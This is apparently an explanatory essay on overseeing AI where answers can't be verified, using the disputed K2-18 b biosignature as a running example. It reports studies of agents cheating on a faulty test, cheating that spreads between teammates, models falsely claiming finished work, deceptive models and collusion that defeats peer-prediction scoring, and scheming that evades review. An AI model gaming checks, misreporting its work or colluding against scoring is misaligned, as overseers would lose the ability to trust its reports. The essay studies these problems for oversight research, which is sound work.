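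The successful experiments avoided this limit because decisive evidence was available. The debaters could quote the hidden text or cite a journal article, or a program could mark the solution. The usual format also forces a choice between two answers, so if one model must argue that the gas is present and another that it is absent, neither will argue that the data are inconclusive, which may be the best answer.

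Changing the question would help in some cases. A judge can't determine whether K2-18 b has DMS, but can check whether the evidence for it survives a particular change to the analysis by running the changed version. None of the debate experiments described here included a question on which the right response was to remain unsure. Researchers could test debate on such questions by simulating spectra and adding a gas to some of them, at levels too faint for anyone to detect reliably. They would know the correct odds for each spectrum, so they could see whether a debate brings judges closer to those odds or just makes them more certain.

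## Scoring answers by agreement when there is no answer key

A supervisor who can't mark an answer right or wrong can still compare it with other answers. A model's answers to related questions should be consistent, and analysts who study the same data separately should often reach the same result. Researchers have turned both ideas into scores that can grade or train a model without an answer key. But models can agree on something false, so these scores are less reliable when models are likely to make the same mistakes.

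### Checking a model's answers against one another

Suppose a model puts the probability that K2-18 b has DMS at 30%. A supervisor asks how likely the next JWST observation is to strengthen the signal, and the model answers 50%. Asked what it would then think of DMS, it answers 70% if the signal gets stronger and 20% if it doesn't. By the rules of probability, today's figure must equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

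$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.45.$$

The model's first answer was 30%, so at least one of its four numbers has to change. The supervisor can establish this without knowing anything about the planet.

The check doesn't identify the bad number, and it is easy to pass. A model that put DMS at 90% would pass if it assigned equal probabilities to moving to 95% or 85%. A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but the absence of one proves very little, because false statements can also be consistent with each other.

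The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions with known answers. All four models got six of the questions wrong. Where gpt-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. On these questions, agreement across repeated answers averaged 0.84 to 0.93 for gpt-4.1 and 0.70 to 0.87 for the Claude models, where 1 is complete agreement. The sample is small, and one comparison had only 12 shared errors, but a few cases are enough to show that a model can be consistently wrong.

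### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction compares the answers of different reporters. Economists proposed it in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people when nobody can verify what they report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model's answer, $A_s$, is the source, and another model's answer, $A_t$, is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target twice, before and after reading the source. The source then earns

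$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

The score is positive if the source made the target easier to predict and negative if it made the target harder to predict.

Take two analysts who each examine a noisy spectrum and report "gas" or "no gas". Each sees signs of gas half the time, and they see the same thing 80% of the time. The expert therefore starts at 50% for either report and moves to 80% for whichever one the source gave. If the reports match, the source earns $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. If they don't, it earns $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$. With this fixed expert, the average scores are:

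| What the analysts do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both report what they saw | 0.19 each |
| One reports the opposite, the other is honest | −0.64 for the liar |
| Both report the opposite of what they saw | 0.19 each |
| Both always report "gas" | 0.47 each |

An analyst who expects the other analyst to be honest scores best by being honest too. But two analysts who both reverse their reports score just as well, and two who ignore the spectrum and always report "gas" score better.

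Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores. The proof assumes that the expert's predictions match how the reporters actually behave. If analysts always reported "gas", such an expert would learn to predict it every time, and they would score zero. Two consistent liars would still score as much as two honest analysts.

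In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of its size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the ratings of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

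Peer prediction was also better at exposing deceptive models when the expert was much weaker than the models, and it worked even when they were over 100 times larger than the expert. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its predictions depend more on other models' reports, improving a lot with good reports and getting much worse with misleading ones.

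Detecting deception is different from detecting error, and the method was less impressive at the second. This is how well three kinds of score correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Size of the scoring model (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
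| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. But with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A supervisor would need questions with known answers to find out how the scores relate to accuracy in a new subject.

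The scoring can also fail when several models are deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. The scoring worked better with a much smaller expert, giving mixed results only when three of the four models were deceptive.

These models were following instructions to deceive. Sincere mistakes are a different problem, because peer prediction is meant to reward reporters for saying what they believe. If most reporters believe the same false claim, they can score well by reporting it, and a lone dissenter who is right can lose points.

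### Training a model to agree with itself

A pretrained model, which has learned from text but not yet from human ratings, may know more than it shows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to bring out that knowledge by having the model label thousands of claims as true or false and then training it on its own labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

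$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - I.$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and the sum is large if the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. $I$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could label every claim true, because those labels would be perfectly predictable.

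The search usually starts with eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if $U$ rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower $U$ so it doesn't get stuck.

The results were surprisingly good:

| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
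| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

People got only 60% on the blogger task, so the model had learned something they couldn't have taught it. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average it matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did worse at mathematics and coding.

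They then built a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model wasn't told this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing, since the model's own idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, in which training for coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates whatever generates the data. A model that learned about K2-18 b from the published literature might combine the findings better than any one astronomer, but coherence alone can't supply an explanation that the literature lacks.

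Later work made the original accuracies look less remarkable. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that just showing the model a few randomly labelled examples recovered 53 to 93% of the improvement from many correctly labelled ones, mostly because the examples made the task clearer. They also found that the original method, which was meant to work without an answer key, used the correct answers in its rule for spotting contradictions in the misconceptions test.

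Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the task of choosing the better reply, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with an answer key could have stopped at the peak, but ICM is meant for people without one.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave several related methods harder tests. In one, they added to pairs of solutions to mathematics problems a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, they asked which political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Political leaning is also a consistent way to label statements, and apparently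 an easier one for the model to find.

The methods were also overconfident. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods scored both with similar confidence. For a claim about K2-18 b, the model might learn to recognise what astronomers usually say instead of what is true, or it might give a firm answer where the data can't support one. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed.

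### What correlated opinions are worth

A supervisor who doesn't trust one model might ask ten. Let $n$ be the number of reviewers, and suppose that their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

For $m$ independent reviewers it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent opinions:

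$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between errors ($r$) | 10 reviewers count as | 100 reviewers count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.5, 90 more reviewers add about a fifth of an independent opinion. The four teams that agreed on water vapour on K2-18 b counted for much less than four independent opinions. The same reduction would apply to a safety assessment that combines many pieces of research by similar models.

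It is easy to measure the wrong correlation, because two accurate reviewers agree most of the time simply by being right. That agreement isn't a fault, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses. This requires knowing which responses are correct. For a question that nobody can check, $r$ has to be estimated from other questions, where its value may differ.

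### How often models make the same mistakes

On questions with known answers, the measured correlations between models' errors are high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

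Some of the judges' shared errors could come from the questions, since some are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated judges whose errors were linked only by question difficulty, and this explained 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. The "correct" answers were also the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

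Larger panels hardly help. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judges to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.36 between judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) obtained 2.0 to 2.2 for 32 judges by a similar calculation. Its other measures, which compare the panel with the full spread of human answers, gave values up to 6.5, so the number depends on what the panel is for.

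A panel with a low count can still beat a single judge. The SynthAVE panel beat each of its members, but in Kohli's study the best single model matched or beat the panel. The best model also beat the panel in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where it was right 90.5% of the time and a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Without an answer key, a supervisor may not know which model is best, and a vote avoids relying on a single model that may be bad.

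Models' errors seem to become more correlated as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, against 33% by chance, and 42% across 349 models on another, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend in 130 models when it compared only models from different developers.

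Errors in the answer key may explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, good models that agree on the correct answer are all marked wrong, as happened in the audit of physics benchmarks. As models become more accurate, such cases may make up a larger share of their remaining errors. I doubt that this explains the whole trend, since weaker models also agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Both studies date from 2025 and cover much weaker models than today's, so the correlation could now be even higher.

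### Cheating that spreads between agents

These panels answered separately, but AI research agents often work in teams and read each other's output, which gives them another way to make the same mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

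Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Those who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record).

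Cheats still influenced other agents after a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% when it had been accepted.

The effect was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and all the tasks were programming problems. The faulty test also gave agents a reason to copy the cheat, because every honest solution failed it.

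Still, the results show that the correlation between agents isn't a fixed property of the models, since the same model behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done. If ten agents have read one another's analyses of a spectrum before reporting, their agreement may reflect one early choice that the others copied. Vaid studied deliberate rule-breaking, not honest mistakes, so we don't know how readily a mistaken analysis would spread. Supervisors could reduce the risk with little effort by collecting each agent's report before that agent reads the others' reports.

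### Getting more independent opinions

More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes don't solve the problem. Kohli tried established methods for weighting the judges, and even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Changing the prompt or the randomness of the models' answers also made little difference.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, ten judges from one family would count as 1.7 independent judges, and ten from ten families as 2.5. Li and colleagues improved small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes, but they needed labelled questions to choose the replacements. One of their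 measures of diversity rose by 25 to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly.

Training reviewers on different data might help more, since models trained on the same papers will have learned the same misconceptions. A developer could, for example, train one reviewer without any of the papers that argue for or against a disputed claim. Kim and colleagues compared models by company, architecture and size but not by training data, so their results don't show how much this would help.

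Checking a claim with different methods is probably the best use of effort. Two reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth 1.8 independent reviewers, the same as ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A second retrieval with the same list of gases is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. A calculation of whether the planet's upper atmosphere could be hot enough to produce the signal can also be wrong, but for different reasons.

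A small share of testable questions would make collusion less attractive. In the peer-prediction example, analysts who always report "gas" score 0.28 more per question than honest ones. Suppose a supervisor secretly knows the answer to 5% of the spectra and deducts points for every wrong report on those. If two honest analysts agree 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 89% of the time. An honest analyst would then be wrong on about 11% of the known spectra, and one who always reports "gas" would be wrong on 50%. Deducting 15 points per error would lower the average score per question by 0.29 more for the analyst who always reports "gas" than for the honest one, just enough for honesty to score higher.

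This works only if the analysts can't recognise the test questions. Otherwise they could answer those honestly and collude on the rest. Vaid similarly recommends that a system for teams of agents accept work only after it passes hidden tests. For planets, supervisors could mix simulated spectra with real ones, much as LIGO's organisers planted signals. But a simulation contains only the gases and processes its makers thought to include, so models could do well on every simulated spectrum and still share a mistake about the real planet.

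## Whether science's ways of vetting claims carry over to AI

Scientists have often discovered truths that nobody could look up. Evan Hubinger, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that supervisors of AI should study how scientists do this and train models in a similar way. A group at the UK's AI Security Institute is more pessimistic. It expects AI research to contain errors that reviewers miss, and points out that in some fields nobody will have a safe chance to correct them.

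### Four sources of scientific progress

Hubinger names four things that drive science forward and gives a training counterpart for each. The most obvious is outcomes, such as whether a drug works or an experiment matches a prediction. The training counterpart is rewarding a model for code that passes its tests. Outcomes can't explain all scientific progress, because some fields advance for years without new experiments. Outcomes also reward people for discovering something but not for sharing it, so an AI company that discovers a better training method may gain most by keeping it secret.

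Peer review corresponds to training a model on a judge's approval. Hubinger is sceptical of all such methods, among which he counts debate, since a judge still decides who wins. Review works in mathematics, where a referee can check the proof, but even there authors can tailor their work to a referee's idea of what is interesting. Elsewhere, researchers under pressure to publish have tried one analysis after another until something looked significant, and whole fields have filled with results that later studies couldn't reproduce.

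He gives more credit to people who care about a problem, work on it in good faith for a long time, and share what they learned even when they fail. The AI counterpart is to let a model spend a lot of computation on one problem, then train it to reach the result directly. This helps only if the long effort is directed at finding the truth. A model trained on its own analysis of K2-18 b would learn the mistakes along with the insights.

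The fourth source is markets, which Hubinger considers perhaps the most successful of all and badly underexplored for AI.

Several people who replied to him doubted that scientific institutions make anyone honest. One had to cut lines admitting that a team chose a chemical because the alternative was expensive, and had watched colleagues learn to oversell their work without saying anything literally false. On this view, science depends on attracting unusually honest people who will work hard for little reward, and its incentives then make them less honest.

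If that is right, the analogy with science is weaker than it looks. Universities hire people whose characters formed elsewhere, and some of them resist bad incentives. But developers shape a model's habits with the same rewards meant to keep it honest, so a review process that favours overstatement would train the model to overstate.

### Paying for an idea before its test arrives

An investor can pay someone for a promising idea years before anyone knows whether it works, and later profits or loses depending on the result. A developer could copy this by training one model to forecast results and then rewarding another model for ideas that change the forecast.

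Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, applies market making to arguments. One model, the market maker, forecasts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the trader, offers the argument that will change this forecast the most. They repeat this until the forecast stops changing.

The trader's reward resembles the profit of a speculator who buys just before releasing some news. Suppose the forecast is $p$ and the argument will raise it to $q$. One dollar buys $1/p$ shares, each of which pays a dollar if the answer is yes. After the argument they are worth $q/p$ dollars, so the profit is

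$$\frac{q}{p}-1.$$

Raising the forecast from 30% to 60% doubles the trader's money. The trader can also profit from lowering it, by buying shares in "no".

In this version the market maker predicts a person's final opinion. A stable forecast means the trader can't find anything else that would change the person's mind, but the person may still be wrong. A forecast of a measurement, such as whether JWST's next observations will strengthen the signal of DMS, would eventually be checked against the actual result.

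Rewarding information for how far it moves a probability can also encourage sellers to leave out context. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, imagine an event with a 10% chance. One fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. If information is valued by the increase in the logarithm of the probability, the first fact alone is worth $\ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$ and the two together are worth $\ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$, so a seller who knows both earns more by withholding the second. For K2-18 b, the first fact might be the three-sigma result for DMS and the second that propyne fits the data equally well.

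Hubinger's repeated rounds help here because a trader can earn more by supplying the correction later. But a trader that plans ahead could then release its evidence piece by piece and get paid each time the forecast moves, so Hubinger wants traders that care only about the current round. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead let buyers pay for information about the information on offer before they decide whether to buy it. They describe their oversight scheme as imperfect.

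A commenter on Hubinger's post raised another limit. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and each argument may add only two numbers. In a debate, one side claims a total for each half, the other side picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and after nine steps the judge has a single addition to check. In market making, the person has to work out the answer from the arguments without trusting anyone's subtotals, which takes 1,023 additions.

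Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making on questions with known answers, using copies of the same model as market maker and trader. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, but the changes for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of about 3. One of the larger models, GPT-OSS-120B, gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. The team only prompted existing models, so the experiment doesn't show what traders would learn to do if market making determined their rewards in training.

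Forecasting works fairly well where results are plentiful. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on 11,488 pairs of AI research ideas to predict which idea would score better on a benchmark. Accuracy reached 77.1%. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 AI experiments that had used over 171,000 hours on high-end chips. When a forecaster with lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting chose which ones to run next, the best improvement found within a fixed budget was 15.8% larger.

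Exoplanet researchers have far fewer than 11,488 settled cases to train a forecaster on. For K2-18 b, they could use the claimed detections of methane, which held up, and water, which didn't. They have no confirmed case of life beyond Earth. A forecaster trained on so few cases would have weaknesses, and a model rewarded for getting high scores from it would learn to exploit them long before new data exposed the problem. If people tested only the ideas the forecaster rated highly, its training data would also be biased, because no results would show which ideas it had wrongly rejected.

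### The difficulty with philosophy

Some questions never produce a result to bet on. Another reply to Hubinger pointed out that neither outcomes nor markets seem to apply to philosophy, and that Hubinger distrusts peer review. That leaves only good-faith work, which requires a model that is already honest and good at philosophy. Current training may work against producing such a model. According to *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, the writer Wei Dai argues that AI abilities are skewed towards short, easily verified tasks even more than human abilities are.

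The problem also arises in astronomy, because deciding how much to allow for unknown chemistry is partly a philosophical question. As a partial answer, a researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians suggested mixing in a few claims that experiments can test. This is the same idea as slipping known spectra in among the real ones. The researcher had not yet tested it.

### Why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research

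Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue against relying on review. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. The final product is a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but think the assessment could still be badly wrong.

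The trouble starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge poorly. Deciding how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one is such a task, much like deciding whether Titan is a fair stand-in for K2-18 b. Human researchers get these judgements wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find AI errors harder to spot:

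- Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that no colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes.
- Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.
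- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The first reason has the best support, because Wen and colleagues measured the effect on programming and question answering. The last is speculation about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks as evidence that current models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. The testers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the results are weak evidence about errors in work that nobody knows how to check. Newer models may also behave better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiment.

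Readers of the paper have objected that people will trust AI research less. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of human-written ones, and the harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. That seems likely for work people already regard as sloppy. But lowering trust in all AI research treats sound and unsound papers alike, and people can't judge how much to lower it without some idea of the error rate. It also does nothing about errors that many papers share.

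### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, someone has to combine their results. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose the probability of scheming was 10% before the research, and each paper makes scheming three times less likely in terms of odds. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to

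$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{3^{10}}\approx\frac{1}{531{,}000}.$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability of scheming is still 10%. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, to the risk. The risk is then about 5,000 times higher than in the first calculation, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory wouldn't bring it below 1%.

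Reviewers can allow for a shared theory if they know about it, just as astronomers can allow for the laboratory measurements of DMS that every team uses. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about links that nobody has noticed or that appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, the arguments of every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

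Relying on a few key papers would make the findings easier to combine, but the result would depend on who picked the papers. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a few new papers that summarize the findings of the whole literature, and scoring them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could at least read these papers. But if the original conclusions shared a mistake, the highest-scoring papers would preserve it.

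### When the mistake does its damage first

Science has survived much poor judgement because later work corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, until experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give up the idea. The mistaken identification of water on K2-18 b harmed nobody and lasted about four years, until JWST observed the planet at more wavelengths.

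A developer that wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may release it, and the release could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error and need agents that get such judgements right the first time. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with research into making AI more capable, where people can recover from a failure and try again.

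How much error is tolerable depends on what people do with the claims. A wrong AI-written paper about K2-18 b could stay in the literature until better data arrived, as the human-written ones did. The same error rate would be intolerable if someone made an irreversible decision based on each paper.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), who wrote the essay under which that comment appeared, is more hopeful about alignment research as a whole. He argues that much of it is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. He expects the worst difficulties in conceptual work, which people can check only by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

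In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated tools can measure, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers. The paper cautions that this result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. One is to train them on a related task that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design good experiments to reveal dishonesty. But it would learn only what those tests measure. To confirm that the skill carried over, people would also have to judge the harder task, which they do badly.

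Researchers can study the first half of this on tasks with answer keys. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the scores of thousands of models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. They split each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. Across larger gaps it helped less and sometimes made a model worse. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, barely matched the rankings based on model scores, so a supervisor could easily misjudge the gap in difficulty.

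Other results are mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems did not improve on harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every training method helped with larger problems of the same kind, but training stopped helping or made performance worse when the researchers presented the same procedure in a different form. That is discouraging for astronomy, where a real planet may differ from the training cases in ways nobody has anticipated.

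All these problems also had answers that a good enough solver could find, whereas even an ideal analyst can't settle the DMS question with the present data. Assigning the right probabilities is the skill that needs to carry over to such questions, but these experiments scored whether answers were correct.

The other route is better oversight, which usually means breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as the pieces are easier to judge. But they also think that experts will still disagree on some pieces that are matters of opinion, and that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to recombine uncertain pieces whose errors are linked.

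### Judging the work and judging its source

A supervisor who can't judge a piece of research can still look into where it came from. Carlsmith calls judging the research itself output-focused evaluation, and looking into its origins process-focused evaluation. Someone checking a string theory textbook, for example, could try to follow the physics, or could look into the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed the book.

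Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were far cleverer, the same story would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a careful 60-page analysis in a scientific paper used to be a sign that somebody had spent months on the problem, but an AI system can produce one in an afternoon.

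For AI, judging the source means studying how a model behaves as tasks get harder to check. If people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it will do on level 3. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception. Neither method is reliable if the model deliberately behaves well when observed, so Carlsmith considers detecting scheming especially important.

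*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* takes the idea further and favours building systems around sound steps, especially for long-range forecasts and theoretical research, where results arrive late or never. The judge needs to know which steps are sound. The four teams that reported water on K2-18 b all used methods that their field accepted, so a judge checking their steps would probably have approved them.

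### Astronomy's practices, one by one

The disputes over Venus and K2-18 b relied on seven practices, and each has a counterpart for AI:

| Practice in astronomy | Counterpart for AI | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data and scripts | Logs and code from every run, including failures | Complete records and someone to audit them | Nobody can read them all, and they may not reveal why the agent made a choice |
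| Independent reanalysis | Many agents analyse the same data separately | Different models and methods, and a count of all runs | Agents share errors, and users can pick the answer they like |
| Wider model space | Agents search for rival explanations | Rewards for finding rivals, and tests that separate them | An explanation may occur to no one, and a longer list brings more chance matches |
| Controls | Data with nothing to find | Fakes that the agent can't recognise | Real data may mislead in ways the fakes don't |
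| Known-answer tests | Solved problems | Answers missing from the training data | Solved cases are few and may be unlike the open one |
| Graded claims | Permissions that grow with the evidence | Pass marks set beforehand | Agents learn to satisfy the grader |
| Waiting for new data | Holding back rewards or decisions | Time | Training needs rewards now, and some decisions can't wait |

Of science's ways of vetting claims, open records look the easiest to carry over to AI. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out AI research from the first idea to the finished paper. Both tended to report the experiments that scored best on the test data, which inflates the results, and readers of the finished papers couldn't see this. An AI auditor that read only the papers detected such flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing.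 With the logs and code, it reached 74%, a large gain for little effort, though a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

AI makes it easy to reanalyze data, which both helps and complicates the vetting of claims. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in 4,946 runs. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of these as valid. Accepted runs on the same data still reached opposite conclusions because the agents made different but defensible choices. Agents told to hunt for support backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible.

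A person who wants a particular answer can keep requesting analyses until a valid one gives that answer. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions and the full spread of results. If every K2-18 b paper had included this spread, readers would have seen early on how much the evidence for DMS depended on the analysts' choices. But the share of agents that find a gas isn't the probability that the gas is there. If 80% of agents find it, that may only mean that most of them tend to use the same methods.

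Agents can also look for weak points in published work. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts tried alternative analytical choices on published studies. Of the 55 findings that changed, 41 were each caught by only one analyst, which is a good reason to use several. The agents narrowed the search, but a medical expert still had to judge what they found. The expert examined five of the changes that one agent had produced and an AI grader had rated most serious. Two rested on methods that were probably worse than the originals, and three only slightly qualified the conclusions.

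AI may add the most by widening the search for explanations. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 analytic choices by Bertran's agents were not on the list the researchers had drawn up, and that at least one of these changed a conclusion. Agents could similarly propose hundreds of ways that DMS might form without life, for chemists to test. But models that learned chemistry from the same papers will probably share the same gaps, so a search that finds nothing should reduce the allowance for unknown causes only modestly.

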